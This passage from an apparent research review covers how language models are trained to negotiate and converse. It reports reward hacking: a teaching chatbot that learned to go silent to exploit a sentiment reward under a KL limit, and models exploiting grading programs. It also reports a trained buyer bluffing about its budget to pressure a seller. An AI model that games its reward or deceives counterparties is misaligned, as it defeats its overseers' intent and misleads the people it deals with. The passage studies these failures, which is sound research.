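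Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 turns of human dialogue from phases in which the player's number of supply centres increased. This was selective imitation, since the researchers used game results to choose which human messages the models should copy. Fine-tuning moved all three models slightly closer to the human profile. On a measure that compares the mix of tactics, the gap narrowed by 2.2% for the model that had been furthest from people and by 0.7% for Magistral. The clearest improvements were in rapport, compliments and apologies, while personal thoughts and reassurance remained difficult.

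Fine-tuning did not consistently make the models' choice of words more human either. Li and colleagues compared how often people and models used words associated with emotion, reasoning and credibility. In three of the nine comparisons, the models moved further from human usage after fine-tuning. The Llama model trained on reasoning examples already used credibility words, which include words about social ties and commitment, about twice as often as people did, and fine-tuning increased this slightly. The fine-tuned models did not play any games, so we don't know whether the small change in style would have made people more willing to ally with them.

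## A teaching chatbot that learned to stay silent: the limits of a KL penalty

A fixed model of human play kept Meta's Diplomacy agents compatible with people while they planned to win. Diplomacy has exact scores, so the human model did not have to make up for a faulty reward. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues tested a case where the original model did have to. They trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it for cheerful replies from a simulated student. Although they strictly limited how far it could move from its original behaviour, it learned to say nothing.

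### Why silence paid

The teacher and the student are both the base version of Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. RL trains one added layer that adjusts Mixtral's word probabilities when it writes the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a separate program scores the reply's sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and that score is the teacher's reward. The conversation ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. The researchers wanted a reward that correlates with good teaching in ordinary conversations but that nobody would want to maximise.

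The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty, with a fixed weight at each token. A low weight failed to restrain the teacher once it found a strategy that brought enough reward, and a weight high enough to prevent this kept it from learning much. They therefore gave the teacher a fixed budget for the whole conversation, of either 10 or 20 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. A budget of 10 nats is enough for the teacher to always do something that Mixtral would do in one conversation in 22,000, and 20 nats is enough for something it would do in one in 485 million. At each token, the trained layer proposes new probabilities and sets how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program blends the proposal with Mixtral's own probabilities to match that amount.

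An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Rewards add up over the conversation, and both sides' messages use up tokens, so many empty replies can earn more than a few happy ones. Suppose a pleasant exchange takes 50 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 10 and earns 0.5. In 250 tokens, five pleasant exchanges earn 4.5 and 25 silent ones earn 12.5.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student's replies were empty too. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or ensure that the student's replies were empty, but it still used almost all of that budget to move towards silence, with moderate success. Cohen and colleagues trained three teachers with the larger budget and four with the smaller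 one. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others, so training usually led to this outcome, but not always.

### A one-off cost

Most of the KL penalty came from the first few replies because Mixtral, like other language models, tends to continue a pattern. It gives an empty line from a teacher a low probability the first time, but not after several others.

Suppose Mixtral gives the first empty line a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 10, the third 1 in 2, and every later one 99%. A teacher that is always silent uses 6.9 nats of its KL budget on the first line, 2.3 on the second, 0.7 on the third, and 0.1 on the next ten combined. These figures are invented, but the trained teachers' KL divergence followed the same pattern.

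This is also why longer conversations did not weaken the effect. The researchers retrained the teachers on conversations of 512 tokens without changing the total budgets, which halved the average divergence from Mixtral allowed per token. The share of empty lines still stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token, which can be tiny even when most of the conversation has changed. A penalty with a fixed weight has a similar weakness if reward keeps arriving, since the model is penalised once for the switch and then collects reward with almost no further penalty.

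The researchers asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher "better" | Less optimised teacher "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral against 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

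The margins of error are at most about 5 percentage points. No people judged the transcripts, although few would probably prefer a teacher who never speaks. A bigger limitation is that every conversation started from the same short transcript, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was more than 10 nats away from the people Mixtral imitates, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral itself. But nobody counted such conversations, and the text Mixtral learned from may include blank templates and broken transcripts as well as real lessons.

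The paper uses a coin to show how such a gap can arise. Suppose the human's coin never lands heads, while the imitator's lands heads 1% of the time. The imitator is good by the usual standard, since the divergence of the human from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. If the optimised model copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the human is infinite, because its coin sometimes lands heads and the human's never does.

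Imitation training makes KL(human ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(optimised model ‖ imitator) small. Neither limits KL(optimised model ‖ human). In the coin example, a model rewarded for heads could produce heads every time with a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator, less than half the smaller KL budget in the teaching experiment.

### Why a good imitator leaves the door open

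A better imitator might seem to solve the problem by giving heads a probability of zero. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal predictor should not do this in a new situation. Their ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. The argument goes as follows:

1. The imitator starts with all the programs that might describe how the human behaves. It gives shorter programs more weight, and each extra bit of length halves the weight.
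2. It compares the programs with the record of what the human did and moves weight towards those that predicted it well.
3. Take any program that predicted well, and add an instruction to switch to some simple behaviour after a certain event, such as "say nothing from the first lesson held on 29 February". If the record contains no such lesson, the original and the altered program have made identical predictions, so the record cannot favour either.
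4. Suppose the added instruction takes 14 bits. The altered program then has 1/16,384 of the original's weight. Since every program has an altered version, the imitator must give the simple behaviour a probability of at least about 1 in 16,000 once the event occurs.
5. An optimiser can adopt that behaviour for good at a total cost of no more than 14 bits, or 9.7 nats. As the behaviour continues, the altered programs predict it correctly and gain weight, so the imitator comes to expect it.

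The imitator correctly allows for the fact that people sometimes behave differently in new situations. This causes problems when an optimiser searches through all the behaviour the imitator has not ruled out and picks whatever earns the most reward.

Theorem 1 in the paper applies this argument to any goal that a program can compute. Suppose that something happens for the first time, and choose any target below the highest expected score that the predictor considers achievable. There is then a policy that beats the target and satisfies

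KL(policy ‖ imitator) < length(goal) + length(event) + length(target) + a constant

in bits, counted over the rest of the agent's life. Each length is that of the shortest program that computes the goal, recognises the event or calculates a number based on the target and the probability of the history so far. The constant covers the code for searching through plans. The authors concede that the third length is hard to interpret, but the first two can be very short. "Add up the rewards" is a short goal, and many new events are easy to describe.

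Neither the humans' own behaviour nor the amount of training data appears on the right-hand side. More data helps only when it includes simple events that had not happened before. The paper also proves that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could therefore imitate people faithfully for a long time, saving its budget, and change course when something new happens.

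The theorem shows that such a policy exists within a modest budget. It does not show that training would find the policy or that the policy would be harmful. The paper's case for harm rests on earlier arguments that near-maximal reward is often bad when the reward leaves out something people care about.

They also acknowledge that no real system performs Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute exactly. They treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and argue that if a problem arises there, we should watch for it as real models become more careful. This gives reason for concern but does not prove anything about neural networks. The experiment supports the claim that optimisation can turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with only a small KL penalty. It does not test the claim that strategies are simple because they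 maximise reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. The researchers also did not vary how unfamiliar the situation was, which is central to the theorem.

Replacing KL with another measure of distance could make matters worse. The paper considers total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some outcomes to others. Under a limit on that distance, only reward-maximising actions become more common, even if the reference model copies the human perfectly.

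### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to use a more cautious imitator as the reference model, one introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models put the chance that a teacher stays silent at 0%, 1% and 2%, and the chance that the teacher answers at 100%, 99% and 98%. The cautious imitator gives silence 0% and answering 98%. The remaining 2% is the probability that it asks the human what to do.

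If the true model of the human is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. A policy therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the human, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the human. The imitator also gives zero probability to anything the human would never do. If the true model was among the initial candidates, suitable settings keep it in the set with high probability. But the cautious imitator cannot remove behaviour that people show. In the bargaining example, where one person in a hundred lies, it would give lying a probability of up to 1%, and an optimiser could still make lying more common.

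Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million models of the agent's choices, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in roughly 4% of those. The researchers also prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero over time.

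Nobody knows how to do this with a large language model. There are too many ways a person might write to list them all, as one can with the travel agent's possible habits. Standard training also produces one best prediction, rather than a set of plausible models from which to take the lowest probabilities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing them might be a first step, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a failure could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The cautious imitator may also have no action it can take by itself if the plausible models disagree about everything.

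Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead propose an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers a very large negative reward possible. After a long run of good results, such a loss seems unlikely in familiar situations, but the agent cannot rule it out in a new one, so its expected reward drops and a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that if the possible loss is large enough, the optimising part of the agent never causes any event with a sufficiently simple description before a mentor has caused it. This agent is not computable either, and it would also avoid harmless new actions, including those that would achieve good results beyond its mentors' abilities.

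On the forum LessWrong, readers of Cohen and colleagues' paper disagreed about whether staying close to human behaviour has a similar drawback. One argued that if we can extend past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extend our idea of normal behaviour to it too. Another replied that rewards extend further, because we can often recognise a good result, such as a win at chess or a cure for malaria, even if we would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept some loss of performance in exchange for safety. That loss is probably smaller in negotiation than in medical research, since a good bargainer seldom needs a move that no person would make.

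Another reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. The reader suggested checking whether a conversation looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. A summary such as "The teacher said nothing for the entire lesson" would stand out, but the reader was unsure whether a model would give it a low probability. Nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

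### Earlier evidence on imperfect rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured how too much optimisation can spoil a result. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to copy its preferences, and then optimised a language model's answers against the copies. At first the gold score and the copy's score rose together, but with further optimisation the gold score fell while the copy's kept rising.

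When the researchers picked the best of n sampled answers by the copy's score, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. RL gave a similar rise and fall with a different formula. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the damage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found the same pattern in methods that do without a reward model.

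In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle closer to that model, much as stopping early would, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also point out that a small, targeted change can greatly alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence. The silent teaching chatbot is an example, and Cohen and colleagues offer their theory to explain why such changes exist.

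Whether a KL penalty works also depends on how often the reward contains extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a model can earn enormous reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the model it started from. If extreme errors are rarer (a "light-tailed" distribution), loosening the penalty can make the model more useful. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, so the failure they describe is more of a concern for other rewards.

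### Do developers still use the penalty?

The abstract of Cohen and colleagues' July 2025 version states that all current cutting-edge language models are trained with KL regularisation. That claim was already too broad, because *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe released that March, drops the penalty for models that learn to reason at length. *DAPO* argues that such models need to move far from their starting point anyway, and it replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, also omit the penalty.

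Other developers have kept the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes varying its strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty or none works best in areas such as mathematics. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents the penalty as a typical part of training on human preferences, where the reward is a learned estimate that the model could exploit.

Researchers keep the KL penalty partly to stabilise training. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, but a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this. *APO* (2025) reports that a model without the penalty learned a reasoning task faster at first but later got worse, and did worse on general tests throughout. Neither result shows that a penalty this weak would stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward.

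A penalty strong enough to do that may also prevent useful learning. In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without protection learned to exploit the grading program in 49.8% of cases under one prompt. A strong KL penalty reduced this to zero, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found a similar conflict when the reference was a policy already known to be safe. If the best policy differed greatly from the safe one, often no penalty strength both blocked the exploits and allowed the improvement.

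Improving the reward can avoid some of this trade-off. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model not to overestimate unfamiliar answers. The language model did much better with a KL penalty than without one when the reward model was ordinary, but did better without the penalty when the reward model was pessimistic.

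## Deal or No Deal with GPT-3.5, with and without human dialogues

Facebook's 2017 negotiators learned both English and the game from the same human dialogues, so their results cannot show which of the two required human data. A pre-trained language model can already write English. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) trains OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the game through self-play without any example negotiations, and compares this with self-play after training on human games. Neither method uses a KL penalty or a frozen partner.

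### One game, three objectives

The rules are those of the 2017 game, in which both players score zero unless the claims they privately enter after the chat add up to the pile. Liao and colleagues changed only the reward:

reward = own points + λ × partner's points

The game is the original one, called semi-competitive, when λ is 0, fully cooperative when λ is 1, and strictly competitive when λ is −1. If a deal gives one player 8 points and the other 5, they earn 8 and 5 in the semi-competitive game, 13 each in the cooperative game, and 3 and −3 in the strictly competitive game. The best possible average in self-play is 7.5 in the semi-competitive game and 15 in the cooperative one.

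### Ten rounds of filtering

In each round, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, which produced 1,000 dialogues, one from each player's side. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the dialogues that scored above the round's average. The updated model then played both sides in the next round, and the process ran for up to ten rounds. In the 2017 work, letting both sides learn had made the English incoherent.

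The training signal also differed from that of 2017, when REINFORCE learned from below-average conversations too, by making their words less probable. Filtering discards those conversations and gives the rest equal weight. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that filtering is more stable because the probability of a good example can't rise above 1, whereas training can lower the log probability of a bad example without limit, which can ruin the model.

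A stable method can still optimise strongly for reward. In the earlier bargaining example, only the counter-offer and the rare lie are above the average, so the filter would discard the acceptances. A model that imitated the remaining dialogues perfectly would lie 3.3% of the time, up from 1%. Its average would then be 6.1, so the next filter would discard the counter-offers too and leave only lies. More generally, a filter that keeps half the dialogues can at most double the probability of any one of them in a round, but ten rounds could raise it about a thousandfold.

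Real fine-tuning imitates its training data less exactly. The filter is also crude. It compares each dialogue with the average of all 500 games, so it keeps some dialogues in which the bargaining was mediocre but the item values were favourable.

In the first round, filtering for above-average scores could hardly select for good bargaining. GPT-3.5 reached a deal with itself in only 6.8% of games, or about 34 in 500, and averaged 0.4 points, so a single point was enough to beat the average. The first fine-tuning set therefore held at most about 68 dialogues, two for each game that ended in a valid deal.

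The untrained model struggled with the game rather than with English. It invented items, lost track of its own item values and relied on error messages to format its moves. Ten other versions of the instructions gave average scores between 0.18 and 0.52, so poor prompting was probably not the cause. GPT-4 averaged 4.3 with the same instructions as GPT-3.5. Two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored above zero too rarely to improve in the first round.

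### Large gains, with people too

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played 1,175 games against the models. They earned 20 cents per point in the semi-competitive game and 10 cents in the cooperative one. Workers in the 2017 study had received a bonus only for a maximal score, so the workers who played these games had more reason to care about every point.

| | Semi-competitive, self-play | Semi-competitive, people | Cooperative, self-play | Cooperative, people |
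|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before training | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Average score after training | 5.8 | 4.9 | 12.1 | 8.7 |
| Deals before | 6.8% | 13.3% | 6.8% | 32.7% |
| Deals after | 96.4% | 76.5% | 91.0% | 64.0% |
| Games with a Pareto-optimal deal, before | 2.2% | 8.9% | 5.8% | 16.3% |
| Games with a Pareto-optimal deal, after | 46.0% | 49.0% | 89.6% | 38.0% |

The untrained model did much better with people in the cooperative game because they helped it, for example by suggesting which items to claim. They had less reason to help it in the semi-competitive game.

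The cooperative score with people peaked at 11.6, two and a half times the starting score, then fell to 8.7 by the tenth round. Cooperative dialogues grew much longer during training, which may explain part of the fall. Liao and colleagues saw people fail to read long messages in full and then submit claims that didn't match. Self-play didn't penalise long messages, because the partner was a copy of the model that processed every word.

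### More deals, but not better ones

Almost all of the improvement with people came from reaching more deals. In the semi-competitive game, the correlation between the number of training rounds and the score was 0.29 across all games with people. When the researchers excluded games that ended without a deal, the correlation fell to −0.04. In self-play, the same exclusion lowered it only from 0.44 to 0.34. The model therefore learned to make higher-scoring deals with itself, but this improvement did not transfer to deals with people.

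The figures in the table fit this account. Dividing the average score by the deal rate gives about 6 points per deal with people before training and 6.4 after, though the first figure is based on very few deals. About two-thirds of those deals were Pareto-optimal before training, and a slightly smaller share were after.

The trained GPT-3.5 performed much like Facebook's 2017 imitation model. In negotiations with people, it averaged 4.9 points, compared with 4.7 for the imitation model. The two models reached deals at the same rate, and 64% of GPT-3.5's deals were Pareto-optimal, compared with 66% of the imitation model's. The workers and their pay differed, so the close match is partly luck. Still, self-play seems to have brought GPT-3.5 to roughly the level of a model trained only to imitate people, without the gains in points per deal that Facebook's planning method achieved.

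Much of what the model learned was to send fewer inaccurate or inconsistent messages. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 check the self-play dialogues for messages that misstated the player's own values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted an agreement, and found that these became less common over the rounds of self-play. This measure counts lies and mistakes together, so it does not show whether the model also became more honest.

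In the semi-competitive game, the dialogues grew shorter and the model used fewer different words. The researchers suggest that long arguments more often went wrong and ended without a deal, so the filter removed them. In the cooperative game, where the models often told each other their exact values, vocabulary held steady or grew. The effect on language thus depended on the reward, even though the pre-trained model and filter were the same.

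### A private habit under strict competition

Self-play failed in the strictly competitive version of the game, although theory supports it most strongly there. So few of these games produced a positive score that the researchers also kept games that ended in a deal worth zero. The models then reached deals with each other more often but did not improve against GPT-4. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

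The model had learned to enter its partner's share instead of its own. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that she will take the book and he will take everything else. If Anna enters "everything else" and Ben enters "the book", the claims still add up to the pile, so the game records a valid deal with the shares swapped. If only one of them enters the other's share, both claim the same items and the deal fails.

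This is a private convention like those in the Diplomacy experiments, and it can develop while the conversation remains ordinary English. Checking fluency or word meaning would not have revealed it.

Liao and colleagues blame the small number of deals, because a few odd successes could then dominate the fine-tuning data. The objective also gives a skilled player little reason to agree, since any deal that isn't a tie leaves one side with a negative score, and that side would do better to refuse. Failing to agree with people is therefore not always a mistake, although it makes the model useless as a negotiator.

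### Starting from 300 human games

The researchers also tested whether human examples would help. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 games from the 2017 dataset, choosing only games that had scored points, and then ran the same self-play. For comparison, they started another model from a similar amount of data from games that GPT-4 had played against itself. The table gives average scores in the semi-competitive game.

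| Rounds of self-play after the start | Human games: self-play | Human games: people | GPT-4 games: self-play | GPT-4 games: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

A model trained to imitate 300 human games scored 4.8 when playing with people. A model that started with no game-specific data scored 4.9 after ten rounds of self-play, which took 5,000 simulated games. Two rounds of self-play then raised the first model's score to 5.7. The human games therefore greatly reduced the amount of self-play needed and led to a higher peak score.

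The model that started from GPT-4's games also reached that peak without human examples, scoring 5.8 with people. It fell to 3.6 one round later, while the human-started model slipped only to 5.5. This might mean that human examples make the model more stable, but the comparison gives averages without margins of error. If the 1,175 games were spread evenly, each model played about 50. Failed deals count as zero, so an average over that few games could easily be off by half a point or more. The lead of 0.8 is therefore only suggestive, and the difference between 5.7 and 5.8 is too small to be meaningful.

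The cooperative game had no human dialogues. The model that started from GPT-4's games scored 11.0 with people before any self-play and 11.7 after one round, about the same as the peak of 11.6 reached without starting data. By the third round it had dropped to 10.5. Starting from good examples, whether from humans or GPT-4, produced the gains earlier, and self-play then stopped helping after a round or two.

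### Was the human data unnecessary?

Liao and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the view that models need human data from the task itself to keep their language understandable. The results support this conclusion over ten rounds of filtering, since people could bargain with a model that had never imitated a human game, and it scored far higher than before training.

The conclusion does not extend to human data in general. GPT-3.5 had learned from human writing, and OpenAI had tuned it with human feedback. Its training text may have included some of the 2017 negotiations, which had been public for years. GPT-4, whose games served as the alternative to human ones, had also learned from human writing. Every condition therefore included human data through pre-training, even those without human dialogues. When Kottur and colleagues trained networks without such pre-training, the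 networks solved their task in a code that no person could read without a key.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They suggest that self-play with a pre-trained model may resemble practice with a varied population, since the model has learned from many people's text. They also suggest that self-play may harm better language models less, or that ten rounds may not have been enough for the model to adapt too closely to itself. The cooperative scores favour the last explanation, because people's results were already falling before the tenth round.

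Filtering may also have been too weak to do much damage. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared it with GRPO, an RL method that scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same question. The models had to compute a whole number from a list of instructions. Before training, the model solved 67.3% of test problems. On one set of training problems, one round of filtering, which fine-tunes the model on its correct samples, gave 66.9%, three rounds gave 70.1%, and GRPO gave 77.8%. The two extra rounds therefore closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. On two other sets of problems, GRPO beat a single round of filtering by 8.4 and 9.2 points.

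That experiment had no conversation partner, so it shows only that filtering can be the weaker optimiser. In one of its control runs, rewarding the model just for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised its accuracy on randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%. This is relevant to GPT-3.5's early gains, because a model that does not yet follow the format can improve a great deal without getting better at solving the task.

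Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to expect more drift from RL than from supervised fine-tuning. They measure drift as the KL divergence of human language from the model, and prove that it has no upper limit under RL that rewards only the final answer, but has one under supervised fine-tuning on a single fixed source of data. Liao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning in every round, but the data came from the latest model each time, so the limit does not cover the whole run. The divergence can also become unlimited when a model almost stops using a phrase that people use, so unlimited divergence does not necessarily mean that the model writes gibberish.

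In Sullivan and Koller's experiments on school mathematics, RL made the reasoning of small Llama and Gemma models harder for other models to follow than supervised fine-tuning did, but it had almost no such effect on a Qwen model. Before training, Qwen produced a correct answer to about 61% of the problems, compared with 8% for Llama. Sullivan and Koller infer that this drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour instead of making existing behaviour more reliable. GPT-3.5's initial deal rate of 6.8% looks closer to Llama's starting point than Qwen's, so its readable English after ten rounds is weak evidence that it would stay readable in a longer or stronger run. However, negotiation has one protection against drift that solitary reasoning lacks, because a partner has to understand the messages.

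### Closest later tests

There appears to be no direct replication of the 2024 experiment. The nearest test is *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in self-play with a form of GRPO. In one of the games, two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and each player must ask about the other's private information to find out who has which value. They exchange messages and then submit claims at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

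The players do best together when the one who values the coins more takes them all, which gives an average of 50 points each. Both can benefit over repeated rounds, since each player gets the valuable coins about half the time. The models told each other the truth about their private information, but they ignored it and learned to claim every coin. Each then got five coins, for an average of 27.5 points.

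A Qwen model averaged 49.9 when its reward was the sum of both players' points, as in Liao and colleagues' cooperative game. The change of reward mattered far more than the model's cooperative habits from pre-training. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models initially showed such habits, with better than greedy results, but RL removed them.

This is consistent with the 2024 results, because greed has different consequences in the two games. Two players who claim everything in Deal or No Deal both score zero, while in this game they still get half the coins each. Piche and colleagues also tested their models only against other programs. Their results show that general pre-training does not guarantee human-like cooperation once RL rewards something else, but not how people would fare with the trained models.

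Success between models is a poor guide to success with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of models each settled on shared descriptions over repeated rounds, but mixed pairs consistently failed to. Prompting the models to be more human-like brought the descriptions close to the length human pairs used, but the mixed pairs still formed no conventions. None of this involved self-play training, so the mismatch can arise without it. Liao and colleagues' models did improve with people, perhaps because dividing a few items depends less on new shared conventions.

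By 2026, researchers were applying stronger optimisation to newer models. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned to out-bargain much larger ones.

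## Price bargaining in 2026: training with and without demonstrations

In April 2026, two research groups published studies on training language models to haggle over a single price. One group applied RL directly to a general-purpose chat model. The other first trained its models to imitate negotiations written by DeepSeek-R1, then applied RL. Neither group trained on human negotiation dialogues, so human text influenced their agents only through the general training of the models they used.

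### A buyer that learns from prices

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Shuze Daniel Liu, Claire Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to act as a buyer. The products came from 930 Amazon listings with price histories. The buyer's budget and the seller's cost are private, and the buyer can send at most six messages. In each turn, a player writes thoughts that the other player can't see, a short message and a formal move, such as an offer of $35.

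If the two agree on a price, the buyer receives

reward = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − cost|

When the budget is higher than the cost, the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus. Suppose the buyer has a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The buyer's reward is 0 for paying $56, 0.49 for paying $40 and 0.79 for paying $30. When the budget is below the cost, no price suits both sides, and any deal earns a negative reward. Walking away always earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1.

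The seller was a frozen copy of the same Qwen model. The program intervened whenever the seller tried to sell below cost, so the buyer could not profit from the seller's arithmetic mistakes. Training used GRPO with no KL penalty. In each of 60 rounds, the buyer took part in 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products.

### Low openings, deadlock, concession and "persuasion"

Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 rounds it learned to open much lower, because cheaper deals scored better. Between rounds 12 and 20 it opened so low that the seller often refused. The deal rate fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising because failed negotiations scored zero. From round 20 to 30 the buyer raised its openings slightly and reached more deals. After that its openings fell again, but the deal rate stayed at about 90%. The researchers attribute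 this fourth phase to "advanced persuasion".

An agent that could send only numbers might go through the first three phases, and there is little evidence that words explain the fourth. By round 30 the buyer had already bargained with the same frozen seller about 15,000 times, so it may just have learned which offers that seller would accept. The researchers did not test the buyer with its messages removed. Their accounts of conversation length also conflict. The main text says conversations grew longer in the last phase as the buyer talked the seller down, while an appendix says they became shorter when a deal was possible.

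The table shows results on 128 products held back from training.

| Buyer | Seller | Reward | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | Qwen3-30B | 0.013 | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | Qwen3-30B | 0.766 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-30B | 0.402 | 92% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | GPT-5.4 | −0.274 | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.182 | 91% |

Part of the improvement came from obeying the rules. The untrained buyer went over its budget in 10% of negotiations with the Qwen seller, and training almost eliminated this. But most of it came from better prices. In completed deals, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 24% to 84%.

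Against GPT-5.4, which had played no part in the training, the trained buyer closed fewer deals than it had with the familiar seller, as Facebook's 2017 agents did when they moved from their practice partner to people. It still scored more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did as the buyer, because it paid much less in the deals it reached. The paper gives the trained buyer's surplus share in completed deals as 0.408, but if a quarter of the negotiations failed and scored zero, that share should be about 0.54. When the researchers told the Qwen seller to be stubborn, the trained buyer's deal rate fell to 40%, although no other model reached 10%.

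### A false limit of $30

The researchers print two negotiations over the cologne, which is listed at $70. The untrained buyer offers $50, and the seller asks for $60. The buyer then offers $56, truthfully calling this its maximum budget. The seller accepts, and the buyer scores zero.

The trained buyer opens at $10. The seller replies that it can't go below $30, which is untrue, since the cologne cost it $23.24. The buyer offers $25 and the seller asks for $35. In its private thoughts, the buyer calls $35 "viable" because it is within budget, but decides to press the seller with an offer of $30. It tells the seller "I can go no higher" and calls this its best offer. The seller accepts, which gives the buyer 79% of the surplus.

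The paper presents this as an example of persuasion, but the buyer's claim that $30 was its limit is false. It could have paid $26 more, and it had just noted that $35 was acceptable. The claim puts pressure on the seller only if the seller believes it. In its private thoughts, the seller gives the $30 cap as one reason for accepting, along with a reasonable profit. We can't tell whether the false claim was decisive, because the seller had already named $30 as its own minimum. People also bluff about their limits when they haggle. But the reward depends only on the price, so reaching $30 with a false limit earns the same 0.79 as reaching it with an honest argument.

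The buyer was trained without demonstrations, but its opening line probably came from its instructions, which include a sample message about an apple listed at $15: "Hello, I'm tight on budget. can you sell it for 10$?" The trained buyer's first message uses nearly the same words and the same $10, although the cologne costs far more than an apple. The untrained buyer had the same instructions but opened at $50. RL may therefore have taught the buyer to copy the example, though one transcript can't show how often it did so.

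The trained buyer writes ordinary English in this transcript, even though its training included neither a KL penalty nor a reward for fluency. However, the study did not measure language drift. Because formal offers are separate from messages, a buyer could probably close some deals with much worse English.

### Imitating DeepSeek-R1 first

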